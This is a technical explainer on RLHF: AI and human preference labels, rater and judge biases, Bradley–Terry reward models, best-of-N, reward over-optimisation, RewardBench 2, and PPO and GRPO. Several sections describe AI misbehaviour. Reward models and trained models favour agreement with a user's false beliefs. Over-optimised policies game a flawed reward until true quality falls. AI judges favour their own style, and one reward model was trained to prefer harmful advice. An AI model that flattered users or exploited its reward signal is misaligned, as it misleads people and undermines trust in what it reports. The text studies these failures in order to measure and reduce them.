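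AI judges often favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of responses in both orders to three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model. The largest model chose the same position both times, and so picked a different response each time, in 18% of pairs, while the smallest did so in 56%. In these cases, the largest model nearly always chose the response shown first, and the two smaller ones nearly always chose the one shown second.

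The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and average the probabilities. Suppose the judge's logit for response X is its real preference, 0.5, plus 1 if X comes first or minus 1 if X comes second. X then gets a probability of 0.82 in first place and 0.38 in second place. A developer who asked only once, with X second, would record the wrong winner, but the average of 0.60 correctly favours X. If the position bonus is constant, the average always favours the response the judge really prefers. A developer who has only the judge's text, without probabilities, can treat contradictory answers as a tie, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* did in its evaluation.

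Asking the judge to compare each pair twice, once in each order, doubles the cost of the labels. It also doesn't correct the judge's preference for long responses, because swapping the order doesn't change the length of either response.

### Written principles, from Constitutional AI to rubrics

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022, was the first complete system to train an assistant on AI judgments. In the first stage, the model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt, and an AI judge chose between them according to a principle drawn at random from a short list.

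People still supplied the labels for helpfulness, so the reward model learned from both human and AI preferences. Lee and colleagues note that this work did not directly compare the two kinds of label.

By 2025, some AI judges were given more detailed scoring criteria. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt that defines each helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and each step of the preference scale, and includes an instruction to analyse both responses before scoring them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the judge to match human ratings. A judge that started from a model already trained to reason scored 75.1% on JudgeBench, a test of AI judges. A judge trained with the same instructions and data, but starting from an ordinary instruction-following model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 53.4%. Detailed criteria seem to be of limited use if the model can't work out whether a response meets them.

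Developers have also begun to use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks a response against. Lambert describes rubric-based rewards as a recent way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers a program can't verify. The criteria for a letter of complaint might be that it includes the date of purchase and a request for a specific remedy, and that it is polite. The reasons for a rubric score are easier to inspect than the reasons for a bare preference, but someone still has to choose the criteria, and the judge still has to interpret words like "polite".

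### Models trained on human and on AI labels

Lee and colleagues made what is still the most direct comparison of human and AI labels. They took existing datasets of human preferences and had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same kinds of pairs. They fitted a reward model to each set of labels and used it to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning. People who had not labelled the training data then compared the trained models' outputs, with three raters for each of about 2,000 test cases.

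The figures in brackets are estimates of what the win rates would have been if the responses had been equally long:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT only | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels against SFT only | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

None of the differences between human and AI labels in this table is statistically significant. AI labels did better on harmlessness, where raters marked each response separately. They rated 88% of responses harmless with AI labels, compared with 76% with human labels and 64% with SFT only. On summaries, combining human and AI labels gave no improvement over human labels alone. When the judge was much smaller, the same size as the model being trained, the resulting model still beat the SFT version 68% of the time.

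Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, including a second call with the order of the responses reversed, and that a human label cost $0.67. These figures use 2023 prices for GPT-4 and Google's labelling service, and they leave out the cost of recruiting and training raters. Specialist raters cost more, and model prices have changed a lot since then, so the ratio of about eleven to one is only a rough guide.

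The study is good evidence that AI labels can replace those of ordinary raters on short, familiar tasks. It is weaker evidence about anything the evaluators would not have noticed, such as a gradual increase in flattery, because they only ranked responses overall or judged whether they were harmful. Lee and colleagues still regard carefully trained human experts as the gold standard for medicine, law and employment. Wang and colleagues add that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, even though they had the strongest models available to use as judges.

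A developer can use both human and AI labels. Liu and colleagues treat an AI label as a stand-in for what people would probably have chosen, and discuss combining many cheap AI labels with a few human ones.

### Where model labels and human labels part

Human and AI labels can differ on particular pairs of responses even if they lead to equally popular models. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied this in *SEAL*, using Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used two versions of an open reward model, from before and after it was trained on this dataset. They also had GPT-4 Turbo mark each response for 19 features, including helpfulness and harmlessness, and worked out from these marks which response GPT-4 Turbo would prefer.

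Even after training on the dataset, the reward model gave the higher score to the response that the human had rejected in 26% of pairs. The table splits the pairs by whether the reward model sided with the human before and after training:

| Reward model and human rater | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed before and after | 48% | 86% |
| Agreed only after | 26% | 74% |
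| Agreed only before | 8% | 47% |
| Disagreed before and after | 18% | 34% |

When the reward model consistently rejected the human's choice, GPT-4 Turbo usually failed to support that choice too, although the two models were trained independently. Revel and colleagues infer that both models share an interpretation of "helpful" and "harmless" that sometimes differs from the raters'. They also attribute the disagreement to ambiguous entries and noise in the data. The reward model was more likely to disagree with the human when the human had chosen a response that GPT-4 Turbo marked as sexually explicit or as a breach of privacy, or had rejected one it marked as harmless.

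Some of these labels are surely rater errors, and a developer could use this kind of disagreement to find them. But when two models agree with each other and disagree with a person, the models can still be wrong, because they learned from much of the same text and may share a bias. Replacing every disputed human label with the models' choice would also erase real human preferences that the models miss.

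### Known tilts and their sizes

Random errors partly cancel out over many labels, but a consistent bias carries over into the score that the developer fits to those labels. Training on that score then pushes the model toward whatever the bias favors.

The biases are hard to compare because researchers measure them in different ways. In the study by Lee and colleagues, for example, both kinds of training made summaries over a fifth longer than the SFT model's. Correcting for length lowered the win rates by 12 points, which suggests that the human evaluators were partly rewarding length. But some of the extra length may have been useful detail, and the correction doesn't separate a preference for detail from a preference for length itself.

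*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) is the classic measurement of whether AI judges favour their own style. Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that models gave themselves with the win rates that people gave them. They thought their data too limited to prove a bias, since the judges also favoured some other models and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

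In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether public reward models, which reflect the labels they were trained on, favor agreement with the user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, wrote 64 responses that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average scores.

| Tilt | Judge | Measured size | Source |
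|---|---|---|---|
| Position | People | Average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, after cleaning | Wang and colleagues |
| Position | PaLM 2, largest to smallest | Same position chosen in both orders in 18% to 56% of pairs | Lee and colleagues |
| Length | People | Win rates over SFT fall by 12 points on summaries and 2 to 3 on dialogue at equal length | Lee and colleagues |
| Length | AI judge | Chosen response longer in 55% of pairs | Curci and colleagues |
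| Own style | GPT-4 and Claude v1 | Win rates for their own answers 10% and 25% higher than people gave them | Zheng and colleagues |
| Agreement with the user | Public reward models | Agreeing with a false belief scores higher on about 30–40% of prompts | Shapira and colleagues |

The near-zero figure for position bias in people is an average, so individual raters could still lean in opposite directions. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, each rater chose the option labelled A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time, which could reflect position bias or better items under that label. An AI judge may also have preferences unrelated to response quality, and the model it helps train can pick them up.

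### Raters who judge answers to their own prompts

In some systems the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Anthropic's early raters did this, and so do chatbot users who see two replies side by side and pick one. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that such users know their subject better than hired raters, but that a company has less control over how carefully they judge. It proposes estimating each user's attentiveness from their past choices and training only on labels from the attentive ones.

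Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement makes reward models, and the language models trained on them, more sycophantic. They suggest that a rater might prefer an answer that endorses a user's mistake because it seems kinder or more supportive, even if the rater knows better, or because the rater may share the user's belief. The second reason will apply much more often when the rater is the user.

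Suppose, as a made-up example, that raters who share a misconception choose the answer that agrees with it 80% of the time, and other raters choose it 30% of the time. If the people who wrote the prompts all hold the misconception and judge the answers themselves, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. If independent raters judge instead, and a fifth of them hold the misconception, it wins 0.2 · 80% + 0.8 · 30% = 40%. Changing the raters flips the majority label, without anyone becoming more honest or careful.

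Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. Whether it holds depends on how much of the preference for agreement comes from shared beliefs rather than from kindness, which would affect an independent rater too. The prompt author's knowledge may also weigh against the conjecture, because people who ask about their own field are less likely to be wrong about it. A fair test would have the prompt's author and a stranger judge the same pairs of responses, and compare how often each prefers agreement to correction.

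Lambert lists the same question as unresolved and credits it to the researcher John Schulman. Separating the two roles is awkward in conversations of several turns, because the author has to see a reply before writing the next message. HelpSteer3-Preference avoids this by using conversations that other people had already had with chatbots.

### What averaging removes

When raters disagree, developers usually combine their labels into one. A majority vote turns a 51–49 split and a unanimous choice into the same label. Averaging the strength of preference preserves more information, but a group in which everyone is indifferent can get the same average as one in which half strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other.

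Wang and colleagues' procedure can exclude pairs on which raters disagree. If two raters slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the scores are −1, −1 and 1. Their average, −0.33, rounds to zero, so the reward model never trains on the pair. If the scores are −2, −1 and 2, the procedure drops the pair from the dataset altogether. This removes a lot of noise, but it also leaves the reward model with little guidance on the questions where people differ.

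Averaging raters' judgments makes sense if they are all trying to report the same underlying preference and sometimes make mistakes. That is the standard assumption, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that it often fails for questions about values. A rater may have no opinion and answer anyway, or form one on the spot from whatever stands out. Raters may also interpret the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, they may disagree even though each is consistent.

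The right response to disagreement between raters depends on its cause. If raters have no real preference, the developer should drop the label or give it less weight. If they read the criterion differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions. If they understand it the same way but want different things, their disagreement is useful information about people's preferences, and a single average label misrepresents some of them.

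Choosing whose labels to keep can change the outcome. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters therefore leaned in a particular direction and added more than random noise. The remaining raters were not necessarily right, and such a filter may also remove people with thoughtful but unsettled views.

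A developer can investigate such disagreements only if the dataset preserves them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* observes that preference datasets often lack reliable rater IDs and usually don't record a rater's state or what the rater had judged before. Developers can store every individual label with an anonymous ID at almost no cost. They can also directly estimate how much of the disagreement is noise by showing each rater a few pairs twice, some days apart and in the opposite order.

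## Fitting a reward score to the comparisons

To fit a reward model to the judges' labels, the developer needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one comes from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Suppose each response to a prompt has a hidden score r, and call exp(r) its strength. The Bradley–Terry model takes a response's chance of winning a comparison to be its share of the pair's combined strength:

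P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r₁) leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))] = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The same formula follows if raters perceive each score with some random error and pick whichever looks higher. For this to hold, the errors must follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

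Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance if its lead is 1 and an 88% chance if its lead is 2. A win rate of p corresponds to a lead of log[p / (1 − p)], so a response that wins 75% of the time is ahead by log 3, or 1.10.

The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 2.20, so A should beat C 90% of the time.

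### The loss and its gradient

The developer doesn't know the scores, so training looks for scores that make the observed labels probable. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a gradient of size 1 − σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is the probability the reward model currently gives to the rejected response being preferred.

| Current gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted chance of the label | Loss | Push on the gap |
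|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely change it, so training concentrates on the pairs it gets wrong. This is efficient if the labels are right, but if a rater clicked the wrong button on an easy pair, that pair becomes one of those in the dataset that change the model most.

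When many raters judge the same pair and disagree, their labels push the score gap in opposite directions, and it settles where they balance. If 75% choose A, the gap settles at 1.10 in A's favour. But most pairs get a single label, and then nothing in the pair itself stops the gap from growing. Developers have usually gone through the data only once, to avoid memorising individual labels. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that this caution is sometimes unnecessary, since eight of their 18 best reward models had gone through the data twice.

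### How a reward model is built

The new output layer of a reward model turns the network's internal vector into a single score instead of a set of logits. The usual design reads this score at the last token, after the network has processed the prompt and the whole response (Puri and Prakash, 2026, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*).

The score is a weighted sum of the entries in the vector. According to Liu and colleagues, the vector has 4,096 entries in a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. If the developer trained only the weights in this sum, fitting the reward model would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' vectors. In practice, training usually adjusts the rest of the network too. Either way, any feature that helps predict the labels can raise the score.

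How well a reward model judges responses depends a good deal on the model it is built from. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model judged mathematics better than ones built from 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and the reward models seem to inherit this strength.

Some developers keep the output layer and train the model to write its verdict as text, such as "A" or "B". Such a model is called a generative reward model, and is essentially an AI judge with extra training on preference labels.

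### What comparisons cannot fix

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 fit a label as well as scores of 101.2 and 100.2, and the constant can be different for every prompt. So scores of 3 for a poem and 1 for an answer about tax don't show that the poem is better.

This is harmless when the developer only compares responses to the same prompt. It also doesn't affect the training objective in principle, since the constant raises every policy's average reward equally. It becomes a problem if someone uses the scores as absolute grades, for example by discarding every training example that scores below 2. To compare different reward models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each one so that the untrained policy's average score was zero. (DPO's loss also depends only on a difference,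 so the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses can fall together.)

### Circular preferences

Scores put responses in a single order, but a group's preferences may not fit one. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though every rater is consistent. A Bradley–Terry fit would give all three responses the same score and predict a 50–50 split on every comparison, when the actual split is 67–33.

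Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, use this example and prove that a score can reproduce majority preferences only if those preferences contain no such circle. They also show that, if raters' rankings vary randomly enough, a circle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. But a circle among mediocre responses does little harm to a reward model if one response beats them all. In another of their examples, one response does, and a fitted score would still rank it highest.

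AI judges also give circular verdicts. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were generally more circular when the models it compared were close in quality, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts were more circular than GPT-4 Turbo's. Much of this circularity probably arises because the judge can't tell the responses apart and its biases decide the verdict, so it may be good that fitting a single score removes it.

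Researchers have built reward models that can represent circular preferences. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a circular component to the ordinary score and improved a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's result on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 1.23%. That benchmark mostly tests whether a model picks the one correct response, so it is a weak test of circular preferences.

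### When raters fall into groups

More often, groups of raters want different things. Training on their labels settles where the gradient is zero, which is where each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the scores therefore rank responses by their average win rate against the other sampled responses. This is the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) stated the result for preference training, and Halpern and colleagues give a short proof.

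For example, suppose raters compare a blunt answer A, a cautious answer B, and C, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. If 60% of raters rank them A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, then A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%. B therefore gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to either alternative. The fitted scores predict that A would beat B only 42% of the time.

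Without C, A would have scored higher. The order depends on how many paraphrases of an answer are in the sample, and Halpern and colleagues point out that language models routinely produce near-duplicates. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting would put A first, since it wins both of its votes. Neither rule is correct in every case. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, which may be what a general assistant needs, but it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

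Pairwise labels may not even reveal that the groups exist. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar score gaps to pairs on which raters disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even after training on every rater's label. In theory, the gap should be small when raters disagree, but because of this finding, a large gap is poor evidence that people agree.

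### Best-of-N

The simplest way to use a reward model is to sample N responses, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N sampling. It leaves the language model's parameters alone, but the responses that users see come from a new distribution, tilted toward high scores. Researchers usually compute the KL divergence between the two with the formula

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

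This gives 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16, and about 10 for N = 60,000. Each doubling of N soon adds only about 0.7, so best-of-N needs a very large number of samples to move far from the original model.

It is also a convenient way to see what an imperfect score does. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses. A good one and a mediocre one each have a probability of 0.49, and a bad one has a probability of 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model partly rewards an irrelevant feature and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Working out the averages under best-of-N gives:

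| N | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 0.635 | 0.537 |
| 256 | 0.640 | 0.403 |

The reward model mostly picks the good response over the mediocre one when there are only a few samples, but with many samples, the bad response is nearly always among them and gets the highest score. A test on ordinary samples would have missed this problem, since the reward model ranks 98% of them correctly.

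### Over-optimisation

In the example, the reward keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls. This is over-optimisation, and either selection or training a policy on the score can cause it.

Measuring it requires many judgments of true quality, which are expensive to get from people. Gao and colleagues therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

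Gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and constants a and b that depended on the proxy and the method, it followed these curves:

best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to get the same improvement, so a KL value that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. In their setup, a KL penalty had only the effect of stopping training earlier.

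Errors in the score don't always make quality fall. If the errors are independent random noise, and both they and the true scores are normally distributed, quality still rises with reward, but more slowly. If the two have equal variance, half of each gain in reward is a gain in quality. Quality falls when the errors are concentrated in the highest-scoring responses, as in the three-response example. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that later theoretical work also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery.

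DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted win rates, as judged by GPT-4, after training with DPO and similar methods.

### What newer experiments add

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much additional data helps. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and N up to 8,192. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach.

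The peak grew roughly with the square root of log M. On such a curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak slightly less than going from 3,000 to 30,000. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

Their theory also suggests how far to optimise a model against the reward score. In an idealised model, the useful KL divergence from the starting model grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so multiplying M by ten adds about 2.3 nats. Going further brings no real gain and risks over-optimisation. They tested this growth with best-of-N sampling and by reweighting fixed samples, but did not train policies.

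Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on votes on Reddit stories. They trained smaller judges to imitate it, some answering immediately and others reasoning first, and used each judge to label fresh pairs from a policy during DPO.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test set. But the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, according to the gold model. Even among checkpoints of a single reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. A judge's accuracy on human-written stories evidently doesn't determine how well it judges the stories a policy learns to write for it.

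Over-optimisation appeared in some of these runs. One policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run. Larger judges generally helped, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. In a separate test with a judge that answered at once, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from under 400 to over 1,100. Stronger optimisation therefore raised the peak over that whole range, and a developer who chose a large β to be safe would have missed most of the gain.

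The gold model is a weak point in this study. It came from the same model family as the judges and answered without reasoning, which may have favoured the judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues had a different AI model compare 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained by the non-reasoning judges won 42, which is close to even. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint of one of these policies began with the same line, yet the gold model still rated them highly.

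One remedy is to collect new labels on the updated policy's responses and retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

### RewardBench 2

Developers can test a reward model before using it. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right, so random guessing would pick the right one 25% of the time. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, and whether a response stays on topic.

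A sixth part, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. If that spread is too large, training might teach the policy to always say "red". The best model in the original tests averaged 84.1 over the six parts but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions.

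These benchmark scores predict best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests, and the correlation between benchmark score and test results was 0.87.

Benchmark scores predict the results of training much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark worked about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different starting model than the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

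The earlier RewardBench had a similar weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. A reward model can also have a good average score despite a serious fault. When Puri and Prakash trained a reward model to prefer harmful advice, its RewardBench 2 score fell by only about five points.

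## Training the model on the score or directly on the pairs

Once the reward model is ready, the developer can change the policy itself. For each prompt x, the usual aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over responses y drawn from π.

### The exact solution

If the policy could be any distribution at all, the problem would have an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues give as

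π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Under the best policy, each response's probability is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, so the probabilities add up to one.

To see why, write the objective as a single average over responses drawn from π:

E[r − β · log(π / π_ref)]

Substituting π_ref = π* · Z · exp(−r/β) turns this into

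β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best choice.

Take the three answers from the temperature example, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and suppose the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.90, 0.217 and 0.148, and dividing by their sum, 1.265, gives 0.71, 0.17 and 0.12. Other values of β give:

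| β | Answer A (reward 0) | Answer B (reward 1) | Answer C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 1.90 | 3.45 |

Most of the change happens between β = 1 and β = 0.25. A developer who tried only 2 and 1 might conclude that β hardly matters, but at 0.5 the rarest answer has become the most common. If the reward model was wrong about answer C, over-optimisation would also begin in this range.

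Only the ratio r/β appears in the solution, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A published β is hard to interpret without the scale of the reward model's scores. Training with a β of 0.1 may change the model moderately if the scores for a prompt differ by 0.2, but drastically if they differ by 5.

The solution also multiplies the reference probability, so a response that the reference model would never produce stays at zero whatever its reward, as Kim, Bai and colleagues point out. A softmax never gives exactly zero, but the practical limit is much the same. If the right answer has a probability of one in a million, a set of 16 samples will include it about 0.0016% of the time. When no sample includes it, the reward model can't score it and training can't reinforce it. Developers can get around this by first teaching the missing behaviour with SFT or by using responses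 from another model.

Nobody can compute π* for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ responses of 200 tokens. Training therefore has to approximate π* by adjusting the network's parameters. According to Shapira and colleagues, reinforcement learning methods such as PPO do this when the network is flexible enough and training runs close to convergence. A run that stops early will fall short of π*.

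### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning needs to know how a small change in the parameters would affect the average reward. The difficulty is that the parameters don't affect the reward of any given response. They only affect how often the model produces it. The average reward is Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y), so its gradient is Σ ∇π(y | x) · r(x, y). Because the gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π / π, this equals

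E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

This is an average over the model's own responses, so the developer can estimate it by sampling. One update works as follows:

1. Sample a response to the prompt from the current policy.
2. Score it with the reward model and subtract the KL penalty, β · log(π / π_ref), for that response.
3. Compute the parameter change that would raise the log-probability of the response, adding up the contributions of its tokens.
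4. Multiply this change by the penalised score and take a small step in that direction.

If all the scores are positive, training pushes up the probability of every sampled response, and the good ones gain on the others only because they are pushed up more. With scores of 101 and 102, it would take a great many samples to distinguish the difference from noise. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score, fixes this by making above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. Lambert explains that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged because probabilities always add up to one, so ∇ log π averages to zero, as does any constant multiple of it. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage.

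Suppose each answer in the three-answer example has its own logit. The expected gradient for a logit is the answer's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. The average reward at the start is 0.12, so the gradients are 0.90 · (0 − 0.12) = −0.108 for A, 0.08 · (1 − 0.12) = 0.070 for B and 0.02 · (2 − 0.12) = 0.038 for C. Answer C has the highest reward, but B's gradient is initially almost twice as large because the model samples B four times as often. Early in training, reinforcement learning mostly strengthens good responses that were already fairly common.

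The KL penalty eventually stops this. At the exact solution for β = 1, the probability of answer C has grown from 0.02 to 0.117, so its penalty is log(5.84) = 1.765 and its penalised reward is 0.235. Answers A and B have become rarer, so their penalties are negative, and their penalised rewards are also 0.235. Every advantage is now zero, so training no longer changes the probabilities.

### What PPO adds

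Sampling is slow, so developers want to take several steps on each batch of responses. After the first step, however, the responses no longer come from the current policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, corrects for this with the ratio

ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the policy that produced the batch. If the new policy is 10% more likely to write a token than the old one was, the token counts 10% more. Left alone, this correction can lead to destructively large updates when the two policies drift apart. PPO therefore maximises

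min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

for each token, where A is the token's advantage and the clip function limits ρ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. If the token's advantage is positive, training raises the probability until it reaches 0.12, where the token's gradient becomes zero. If the advantage is negative, training lowers the probability until it reaches 0.08. Because of the minimum, a token with a positive advantage still has a gradient if other updates have lowered its probability to 0.07, so training can raise it again. Lambert reports that one to four steps per batch are common.

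Clipping limits how far the policy can move from the previous policy in one batch, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the reference model. Clipping alone would not prevent a token's probability from rising by 20% on every batch, which would take it from 0.05 to more than 0.5 in 13 batches.

PPO's other addition is a value model, a second network that takes an unfinished response and predicts the reward the finished response will get. A token's advantage is roughly the change in that prediction when the token is added. Suppose the response so far is "The president of South Africa is" and the predicted reward is 0.7. If the next token is "Jacob", the prediction might fall to 0.2, so "Jacob" gets an advantage of −0.5 and the harmless words before it are not penalized. Without a value model, every token in a response has the same advantage.

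PPO takes a lot of computation. The developer has to run the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model, and the value model's predictions are poor until it has learned from many responses. Liu and colleagues list repeated sampling and value estimation among the main reasons for interest in simpler methods.

### GRPO and scores relative to the group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of response i in a group of G is

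Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, and GRPO then uses PPO's clipped ratio, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes.

If a group of four responses gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average reward is 0.5. Subtracting it from each reward gives advantages of 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and dividing these by the standard deviation, also 0.5, gives 1, −1, −1 and 1. Training then raises the probability of everything in the first and fourth responses, including any caveat or flattering opening, and lowers the probability of everything in the other two.

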